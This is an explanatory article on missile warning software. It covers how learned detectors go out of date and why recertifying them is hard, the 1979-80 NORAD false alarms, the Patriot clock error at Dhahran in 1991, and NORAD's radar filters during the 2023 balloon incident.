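# Retraining and recertifying nuclear missile warning software

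## How missile warning software works, who approves it and why detectors go out of date

Nuclear missile warning software analyzes signals from satellites and radars to assess whether a missile attack has begun. The United States and Russia have relied on it since the Cold War, because a long-range missile reaches its target in half an hour or less, which is too little time for analysts to search the raw data by eye. The core of the software is a detector, a program that decides from sensor data whether someone has launched a missile and, often, which type it is. Engineers write some detectors as explicit rules. Others are learned, meaning a computer fits them to recorded examples of launches and harmless heat sources.

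Missiles change, so a detector gets worse at recognising them unless it is updated. But a detector whose warnings can reach a president needs long testing before people can trust it, and any change, even an improvement, makes it uncertain again whether the detector works. Certification is a named authority's formal decision that a specific version may be used for a specific mission, and the version that currently has this approval is the certified baseline. Retraining fits a learned detector to new or additional data, which produces a different version that the old certificate does not cover.

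### From launch to the President

If Russia launched an intercontinental missile at the United States, infrared sensors in space would pick out the booster's plume of hot gas against the background of the Earth, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The main US satellites for this work form the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Most orbit about 22,000 miles up, where each stays above the same part of the globe, while sensors on elongated orbits cover the polar regions. Their predecessors, the Defense Support Program satellites, first flew in 1970. The Space Force retired the last two only in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026).

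Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a nuclear disarmament specialist at Princeton, told the New Zealand Herald that US satellites would detect the plume of a North Korean missile within one minute.

The fullest public account of the next steps is SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018, which its director summarised in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). Newer rules may have since replaced parts of it. Under the 2011 instruction, satellite data travel through relay stations to a control station at Buckley in Colorado, where software combines them into event reports.

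A newer generation of satellites in low orbit will do much of this processing on board, and the auditors' description of them gives an idea of what such software does. A processor searches the raw images for possible targets. It joins the detections into a track, which records the object's position, brightness and motion across the field of view, and then converts the track into a standard message.

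Strategic reports from Buckley enter the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA), the network of sensors, centres and links through which leaders learn whether North America is under attack. Its hub is the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Meanwhile the missile climbs into view of ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and England, and the radar tracks can confirm or contradict the infrared report. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command, assesses whether the event is an attack on North America, and the assessment goes to the President and military leaders.

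All of this has to fit into the flight time, which is about thirty minutes for land-based missiles. Part of that time is spent confirming that the attack is real, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Another Nuclear Threat Initiative analysis subtracts the time the United States needs to fire back, which is two minutes for its land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes for the warning centres, the commanders and the President together. Blair estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that the President would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to launch the country's land-based missiles.

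Radar alone gives leaders much less warning time. The first US early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, and satellites increased that from the early 1970s. If the geometry has not changed much since then, leaders lose roughly half their warning time when an infrared detector misses a launch, along with one of their two independent sources of evidence.

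A submarine can fire from much closer than a land-based launcher. Public figures for how long American leaders would have to respond are hard to find, but Postol (2022), a physicist who studies missile systems, estimated that Russian radars would give Moscow seven to eight minutes in a US submarine attack. Postol puts this at a quarter to a third of the time US leaders would have, but that ratio fits the half-hour flight of a land-based missile, not an attack from a submarine off the American coast. Seven minutes leaves little time to investigate a doubtful report, so the software must already be reliable when a warning comes.

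### Detection, discrimination and notification

SI 534-16 divides warning into three roles. Detection means identifying an event, such as a missile launch or nuclear explosion, against known satellites and background noise that includes aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means separating events that threaten US interests from those that do not, using characteristics such as launch location and direction of flight. Notification means sending the results to command centres by computer link or voice. Each role involves a trade-off between doing the job and producing anomalous reports. Operators can adjust this trade-off, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

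An invented example shows why. A detector scores each heat source by how closely it resembles a missile. Harmless sources score 0 on average and missiles score 5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the detector reports everything above 3, it reports 0.13 percent of the harmless sources and misses 2.3 percent of the missiles. Raising the threshold to 4 cuts the false reports to 0.003 percent of harmless sources, but the detector then misses 16 percent of the missiles. Because the two curves overlap, no threshold brings both errors to zero. Only a better score, from better sensors or better software, can reduce one error without increasing the other.

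US commanders choose different settings for theatre and strategic warning, though both rely on the same satellites. Theatre warning protects troops in a region from short-range missiles, which arrive so soon that commanders there accept more false reports in return for speed. The instruction calls this "assured" warning. Strategic warning, which bears on nuclear retaliation, has to be "unambiguous", a word the instruction uses throughout. Hayes considers this requirement unrealistic because real information is normally degraded. The arithmetic above supports him, since it shows that commands can require errors to be rare but can't expect to eliminate them.

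A false alarm is a report of a missile event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for reporting. A missed attack is a real attack that the system fails to report. SI 534-16 classes any missed missile event in the theatre system as "mission failure". Missile typing means assigning a detected missile to a class or model. It can fail even when detection succeeds, for instance when a crew reports a short-range theatre missile in a strategic category. The type matters because it prompts particular actions at higher levels.

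These definitions apply only to reports that a human operator has released or failed to release, so they leave out most of the software's errors. According to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official Space Force article, personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Operators discard nearly all of these before anyone outside the control station hears of them. The ratio is probably rough, since it implies five or six real events a month, whereas Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley. Whatever the exact ratio, people already do much of the filtering, and the Space Force has wanted to hand that work to machine learning.

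### Why a learned detector goes stale

A learned detector's information about missiles comes only from its training examples. Suppose an adversary fields a missile whose engine burns for less time and with a dimmer plume than any in the training data. The invented detector, with its threshold at 3, gives the new missile an average score of 3.5 instead of 5 because it resembles the old ones less. The detector misses 31 percent of the new missiles, compared with 2.3 percent of the old ones. It is now a stale detector, meaning that its training data no longer match its inputs.

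Harmless sources still score as they did before, so the number of false alarms stays the same and the crew notices no change until the adversary launches the new missile, whether in a test or an attack. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would bring the misses back to 2.3 percent but cause fifty times as many false alarms. Retraining the software on examples of the new plume instead changes the score itself, which may separate the new missile from the clutter again.

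A change of trajectory has a similar effect. The GAO report notes that ballistic missiles follow predictable paths. Current US satellites have difficulty detecting, identifying and tracking hypersonic weapons, which heat up as they travel fast through the atmosphere. A detector trained to look for a ballistic arc after a bright boost phase may discard such an object or predict the wrong target.

Staging, when one booster section burns out and the next one lights, mostly affects identification of the missile's type. The plume fades and then brightens, and a classifier may rely heavily on the timing. If a new missile stages earlier, the classifier may mistake it for an older missile that staged at about the same time. It may also assign that label high confidence, because an ordinary classifier divides all the probability among the types it was trained on and has no category for unfamiliar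 missiles.

Detectors can also go out of date when no missile has changed. John Stengel, a director at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, told the trade publication C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors in space produce more false tracks. The Space Force plans to follow SBIRS with more sensitive satellites, and GAO says that separating targets from clutter is harder from low orbit because satellites there move fast relative to the ground. Old recordings may therefore differ too much from the background that a new satellite detects to represent it well.

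Rules written by hand go out of date too. If an engineer has told the software to ignore any heat source that lasts less than a minute, it will miss a missile that burns for less time than that. But the engineer can read the rule, change one number and work out which past cases would now come out differently. Retraining may change thousands or millions of parameters, and improving detection of the new missile can cause unexpected errors on old ones. That makes a retrained detector much harder to recertify than an edited rule. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that security planners have historically favoured nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. The difficulty of recertifying retrained detectors helps to explain this preference.

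### Three approvals that people confuse

Certification for the warning mission establishes that a system's data are good enough for leaders to rely on when judging an attack. In 2011 a Strategic Command office known as J65 certified the satellite data, while configuration control boards governed changes to the architecture. Nuclear surety certification covers whether equipment or software could contribute to an accident, an unauthorised launch or a loss of control. It is part of the US programme for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. An authority to operate is a security official's acceptance of the cyber risk of running a system, so a system can hold one even if its warnings are wrong.

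Press releases also use the term "operational acceptance", which means that a military unit has taken delivery of a system and agreed to use it. Operational acceptance alone does not show that the system is certified for strategic warning.

### Machine learning in US missile warning in 2025 and 2026

No public source shows a learned detector in use in the certified strategic warning chain. Mishra and Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, write that early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) likewise describes the existing systems as semi-automated and dependent on operators to interpret incoming information. In his 2025 posture statement as commander of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton promised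 a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. He also mentioned opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that AI/ML was not yet in place there.

The best-documented candidate is a filter called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. It uses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify the track as real or false. Sodders describes a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, in which the filter could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real events. Based on the Space Force's ratio of false to real tracks, operators would still face about 240 false tracks for every real one.

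The perfect record on real events is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The article does not give the number of real tracks in the study. If they were as rare as in daily operation, there were only about 83, and a filter that passes all 83 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A study with thousands of real tracks would support a much stronger claim, but even that study would not show how the filter treats a missile that does not exist yet.

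Stengel acknowledged that last problem, saying that developers have to add other countries' new and modified weapons to the training scenarios. He also said that the software would present a doubtful track to the operator, who makes the decision, whereas the Space Force article describes reducing the number of false events that operators see. The difference matters a good deal for safety, because an alert operator can overrule an out-of-date filter that only labels tracks, but not one that removes them.

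The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by early 2025, but no public announcement of its acceptance has appeared. Writing in late 2026, Agahi still describes the filter as software that Northrop was developing in 2024.

A second candidate has reached operators, though its role in strategic warning is unclear. On 23 September 2025 a squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software for the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the ground system that will serve both SBIRS and its successors. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said that it could now improve the operational system continuously. The announcement by Space Operations Command, the Space Force command that received the software, does not mention machine learning or ITW/AA certification. It quotes the squadron's commander describing a platform for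 "missile warning battle space awareness and technical intelligence". SciTec should know what its code contains, but "AI/ML throughout the stack" could cover anything from image clean-up to deciding that a launch has occurred, and the company has reasons to use the phrase loosely.

Other work is at an earlier stage. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, gave Lockheed Martin $5.2 million to prototype algorithms that identify a missile's type, according to Reim's *LM To Prototype New Algorithms For OPIR Missile Tracking Satellites*. It is unclear from the announcement whether the algorithms use machine learning. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a research prototype from 2024 that supports a human analyst. It combines a probabilistic classifier for infrared satellite data, a filter for false data and a tool that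 compares a track with historical ones. NORAD's Pathfinder system merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner cite it as an example of machine learning in warning, but they describe data fusion, which is a different task from deciding whether a heat source is a missile.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI tools that would combine video, radar, satellite and intelligence data into alerts with confidence scores. According to the request, quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), it is hard to "keep threat models current" with existing tools. The unit would accept "automated workflows" as well as those that keep an analyst in charge. It wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

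Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude about these systems. The released copy of SI 534-16 omits the ten measures by which the military judges theatre warning and part of the definition of mistyping. The error rates of the certified strategic system and the contents of any training set are not public. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, think it reasonable to assume that AI is already entering nuclear command systems, but they infer this from official hints and laboratory partnerships with AI companies, and do not identify a fielded AI detector. If a classified one exists, its approval probably rested on the belief that testers can establish in advance how a system will behave. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), warns that this belief may no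 longer be valid for AI.

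## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 NORAD was still testing software for its main computer system at Cheyenne Mountain on the same computers it used to watch for a Soviet attack. By 1981 the system, 427M, had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD officials had recognised that testing on live equipment was a problem and had asked for a separate computer, but did not get the money, according to a declassified message summarised in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).

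NORAD sent its warnings to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup for the Pentagon centre in Maryland. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), is the fullest public account of how the posts worked together. Satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. Other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers.

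When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a telephone conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference among themselves. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference, which nobody had ever called, would have included the President. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 conferences about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. They held some of the routine conferences because crews had moved or reconfigured a sensor that might then give odd readings, so the command already treated equipment changes as a possible source of false reports.

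Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Two concerned real events: a falling rocket body that an Oregon radar reported as a missile in October 1979, and a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980. The other two were the false alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. GAO adds a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but this is probably a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the event below the level of a threat assessment conference.

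### 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing the 427M computers with a simulated Soviet attack when the simulated missiles appeared on the live warning display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The system automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memo to President Carter, delivered through a military aide, William Odom (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

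The staff at NORAD could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the President would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that their direct feeds did not match the warning. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display.

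According to Brown, the conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, and no nuclear forces raised their alert level. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data was transmitted for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may refer to different events, the conference's conclusion and NORAD's formal assessment.

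Accounts differ more seriously on how the test data got onto the live display. In the popular version, given in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician loaded the wrong tape. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, also blames human error, but says the mistake was connecting the computer that held the test tape to the live warning system. The National Security Archive rejects the wrong-tape story and concludes that the simulation moved inexplicably from a software test to the regular display.

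NORAD's investigators never determined what caused the failure. They spent four months on it and ran a final test in February 1980, but could not reproduce it. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. A stricter procedure might prevent a technician's mistake, but it would not reliably stop a computer from moving data to the wrong place by itself. Because the cause was unknown, the safer remedy was to keep tests off the live system.

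Brown at first relied on a procedural fix. The memo assured Carter that a recurrence was now impossible because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

On 5 March 1980 the computer at a new radar site, which was not yet operational, treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position during a test, and the station transmitted simulated data as real. Both errors led to missile display conferences, but no forces reacted. Organisers of the second test had briefed all participants 72 hours in advance and opened a voice line between them, so everyone recognised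 the mistake immediately.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and the display in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, officers took no alert action and NORAD began a technical investigation.

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number had risen, and it soon reached 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes SAC still ordered its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers had to leave quickly to survive a real attack. The display then cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Six minutes after the first false report, however, SAC's screen showed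 2,020 land-based missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly hit their targets.

Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts showed different numbers. Closing the incident took much longer. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference triggered its own precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

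Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a communications multiplexer, which formatted the main computer's results for transmission. To test its lines, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a filler message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and showed nothing wrong, and NORAD could not see what the multiplexer was sending to the other posts.

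According to Borning, these messages did not use any of the standard methods of error detection. In one simple method, the sending computer would add up the digits of the missile count and transmit the total with it. A count of 000 would have a total of 0. If the chip changed the count to 020, the receiving computer would calculate a total of 2 and reject the message because the totals did not match. The sender must calculate the total before the message reaches the faulty part, since a total calculated afterwards would match the corrupted count. NORAD later added a cyclic redundancy check, which works on the same principle but uses the remainder from a kind of division instead of a sum, and so catches many more errors.

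The evidence that the chip caused the false alarms was strong but incomplete. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Congress that outside experts agreed there was a high probability that it was the source (House Committee on Government Operations, *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981). But in July 1980 Brown reported that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Random 2s in the missile counts also do not explain the count of 9,000 on 28 May.

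After 3 June, NORAD installed a program that was supposed to recognise the false message if it came back. NORAD also ran the equipment in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce and locate the fault. The fault returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and Maryland's showed 2,020. The new program did not immediately identify the error, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the officers went no further than a missile display conference, though SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

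The new program is the clearest example in these events of a software update that failed in live use. NORAD had installed it within three days and had no off-site facility to test it. Officers then switched to a backup computer, which had completely different hardware and software and lacked some of the displays for detailed attack assessment. It took five months to restore official confidence in the system. Brown approved returning 427M to normal operation on 6 November 1980, after outside experts and the Joint Chiefs had recommended it.

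### The remedies and a bad detector update

Because of the 1979 false alarm, NORAD got the separate test computers it had previously failed to get. Approval took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The $16 million off-site test facility in Colorado Springs reproduced the functions of 427M on equipment with no physical or electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. It began limited operation on 29 September 1980, with full operation due in March 1981. Developers could now deliberately overload new software to see whether it broke, without any risk to the live displays.

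GAO concluded that a false alarm like the one in 1979 should not happen again. That conclusion was reasonable for the central computers, but the errors of March 1980 began at a radar site and a satellite ground station. A test facility for Cheyenne Mountain would not by itself stop simulated data from leaking out of those sites.

To deal with the June fault, NORAD changed the filler message to report only the condition of the line, with no missile count. New programs traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. A new display showed NORAD what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm sounded whenever a real warning went out. The four posts had also begun to keep a voice line open. Previously, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning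 with the direct sensor data.

The Air Force also tightened its control over changes. It checked more than 400 circuits and corrected errors in both the wiring and the documentation, which means NORAD's records had not exactly matched the equipment in use. An outside audit of the software was more favourable, finding that programmers rarely edited the machine code directly, did so under tight control, and kept new releases to a manageable size. In January 1981 a new System Integration Office took responsibility for the technical integrity of the entire warning chain.

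These measures would have given uneven protection against a bad detector. If retraining had caused a detector to mistake gas flares for missiles, tests at the off-site facility would have revealed the problem only if the test data included similar flares. The message checks would not have helped, because they establish whether a message matches the computer's output, and that output would have been wrong.

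Comparing NORAD's warning with the direct feeds would expose a bad detector only if the detector ran in NORAD's central computers. The errors of November 1979 and June 1980 arose in those computers or downstream of them, so the direct feeds remained correct. A bad detector in a satellite ground station would report the same false launch to all four posts by both routes, and only the radars could contradict it.

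If a detector missed a new type of missile, the fault would be even harder to find, because the detector would produce no message for anyone to check. Engineers could expose the fault at the off-site facility if they had a recording or a good simulation of that missile. Otherwise, the best of these remedies would be good records and an independent backup, which would let NORAD return to an older version once someone noticed the problem.

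### Whether changes caused the alarms

Six false alarms between November 1979 and June 1980 have a documented cause inside the warning system, unlike those involving the rocket body and the Soviet exercise. Three came from tests, on 9 November 1979 and on 5 and 6 March 1980. The other three came from a component that apparently failed on its own, in equipment nobody had altered. NORAD was partly responsible for the 6 June alarm, because it was running the suspect equipment on live lines at the time to study it.

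Work on the system caused false alarms, mostly because testers had not kept simulated data separate from real data. New software assessed a target incorrectly only once, on 5 March, and that target was simulated. No source describes an updated detector mistaking a harmless heat source for a missile.

The public documents do not give the number of tests and updates that passed without trouble, so the risk of each change cannot be calculated. Three alarms would be a serious failure rate if there were 100 tests, but would suggest that testers were already careful if there were 10,000. NORAD estimated that computers and communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but it kept no records of such incidents before June 1980.

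A ban on changes would probably have prevented the November 1979 alarm, but not the 1980 chip failure. It would also have left in place the message format and the lack of error checking that allowed one cheap chip to generate false warnings of a nuclear attack.

Hart and Goldwater thought the warning system changed too slowly. A typical upgrade took five to seven years, and most equipment was obsolete before anyone used it. They blamed the government's rules for buying computers and wanted an exemption for missile warning. GAO found no evidence that these rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms. NORAD had bought the 427M equipment in the normal 34 months, but developing the software and putting the system into service took so long that the whole project was expected to take 155 months, compared with 64 for a typical system. GAO blamed divided management and an order to use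 standard military computers that were too small for the job. Because of the computers' limited capacity, NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements indefinitely.

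## Software updated too late: Patriot in 1991 and NORAD's radar filters in 2023

NORAD's upgrades took years, but the US Army rewrote the software for its Patriot missile defence system within days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Patriot is a ground-based system whose radar tracks aircraft and missiles and whose computer directs interceptors at them. Engineers had designed it to shoot down Soviet aircraft, and a version completed in 1988 could also track Soviet ballistic missiles, which flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. Iraq's Al-Hussein, a Scud missile modified for longer range, flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, and Patriot could not engage it. In *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO testimony to Congress, Davis (1992) said that the Army and its main contractor solved this problem in less than a week.

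The Army also dealt quickly with false targets. When the air war began in January 1991, stray signals from American aircraft, airport radars and test equipment entered the unshielded back of Patriot's radar, and the software misidentified some of them as missiles. Batteries fired 22 or 24 interceptors at false targets, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. On 18 January a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, received credit for shooting down a Scud, though Iraq did not attack the area until two days later. The Army changed the software, put makeshift shrouds on the radars and let operators, rather than the computer, decide when to fire. The department found no sign that Patriots engaged false targets after 23 January.

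GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports six software changes during the conflict. Installing each one put a battery out of action for at least one to two hours. On 25 February 1991, a software error kept a battery at Dhahran from tracking a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had finished the corrected software nine days earlier, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

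### The clock error at Dhahran

Patriot's computer follows a missile by predicting where it will be next. Once the radar detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer uses the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a small region of the sky where it should reappear. This region is called the range gate, and the computer ignores everything outside it. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire. An error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

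Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so an hour after start-up it stood at 36,000. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, so the computer had to cut it short to fit its 24-bit registers. Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046. The calculated time therefore fell behind by about 0.0000000954 seconds with each tick.

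In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, and 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 is 0.343 seconds. A Scud flying at 2,000 metres per second travels 687 metres in that time. GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

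Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software from Huntsville, Alabama, said that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The designers had expected crews to run Patriot for only a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection, but the batteries in Saudi Arabia mostly stayed in place. Alpha Battery, at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud came, and its gate had shifted five times as far as it took to lose a target.

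Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, noticed that the rounding error alone could not explain this. Tracking a missile requires only the time between two radar pulses, and if the recorded times of both pulses are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors almost cancel. If two pulses came one second apart after 100 hours of operation, the computer would calculate the interval as 0.999999 seconds and misplace the gate by about two millimetres.

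According to Skeel, one of the wartime updates stopped the errors from cancelling. It added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time, but the programmers did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. In the same example, it would calculate an interval of 1.343 seconds and look for the Scud 687 metres too far along its path.

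Skeel cites only "further inquiries" for this account, and GAO does not mention the routine. But some mismatch of this kind probably existed, because a consistent rounding error would have done almost no harm. If Skeel is right, the failure at Dhahran began with an incomplete update. Going back to the pre-war software would have removed the mismatch but left Patriot unable to engage the Al-Hussein.

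### Ten days to deliver the fix

American commanders had little data on how Patriot was performing. The system had no built-in recorder, and they decided against external ones because they feared that recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. Army officials thought such long runs were unusual, but they confirmed the error and released corrected software on 16 February.

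The fix took five days to write and ten to deliver. Army officials told GAO that arranging air and ground transport in wartime had caused the delay. Thirty years later, the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, wrote that the software left McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey on 23 February, reached Riyadh on 24 February and arrived in Dhahran on 26 February. If so, the software spent seven of the ten days in the United States, and the journey itself took only three.

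The Alliance is not the most reliable source, since it also repeats the story of the successful interception on 18 January. But its dates fit the Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), according to which the software was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February.

Those documents also suggest why nobody hurried to fix the clock error. Technicians considered it a minor problem, less important than other improvements they were making. The programme office reported that the change had seemed insignificant because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". Crews could hardly overlook a false target, because they saw interceptors fly off at nothing, but a battery with the clock error looked normal, even after running for 100 hours, until a real Scud arrived.

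Crews could have avoided the error without the new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to 20 percent at most, with the battery off for about 0.3 percent of the time. The lieutenant general who directed the Army Staff later wrote that a restart would have made the miscalculation less likely.

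The Army never gave that advice. On 21 February the Project Office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming. It did not tell them how long was too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They could have calculated the limit from the Israeli data, since a 20 percent shift in eight hours means a 50 percent shift in 20 hours.

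An instruction to restart every few hours would probably have reached the crew in time. The Scud struck at 8:32 p.m. on 25 February, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*. Counting back 100 hours puts Alpha Battery's last restart on 21 February or shortly before. The message went out around that day, so a clearer instruction would have had four days to arrive.

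A restart might not have saved the 28 soldiers. It would have given Alpha Battery a chance to fire, but the Scud broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, which would have made it harder to hit. The only other battery in range was out of action. The Patriot project manager claimed success against more than 80 percent of the Scuds the system engaged in Saudi Arabia, but Davis found that the records did not support the figure. Army investigators said they would never know for sure why the battery did not fire, although they considered the software error the most likely reason. GAO independently checked the program's instructions and confirmed the error.

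### NORAD's filters and the Chinese balloon

NORAD's radars had a blind spot in 2023 because its staff deliberately filtered out slow objects. A sensitive radar picks up echoes from birds, weather and other slow clutter, so operators use velocity gates, which discard anything moving more slowly than a chosen speed. They can also filter by altitude. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, explained this to reporters on 12 February 2023, according to the Department of Defense's briefing transcript, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023).

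The filters suited a command looking for bombers and missiles, but a balloon drifts at the speed of the wind. For example, a hypothetical filter that removed everything slower than 100 miles per hour would remove a balloon drifting at 60, along with the birds. Lowering the threshold to 50 would reveal the balloon, but also any clutter moving at 50 to 100 miles per hour. Small objects make the problem worse because they return weak echoes. VanHerck did not describe a separate filter for size, and NORAD has not published the real settings.

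On 27 January 2023, US Indo-Pacific Command alerted NORAD to a Chinese surveillance balloon north of the Aleutian Islands (Glesby and Lackenbauer 2025, *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America*). The balloon, up to 200 feet tall, crossed Alaska, western Canada and the continental United States before a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

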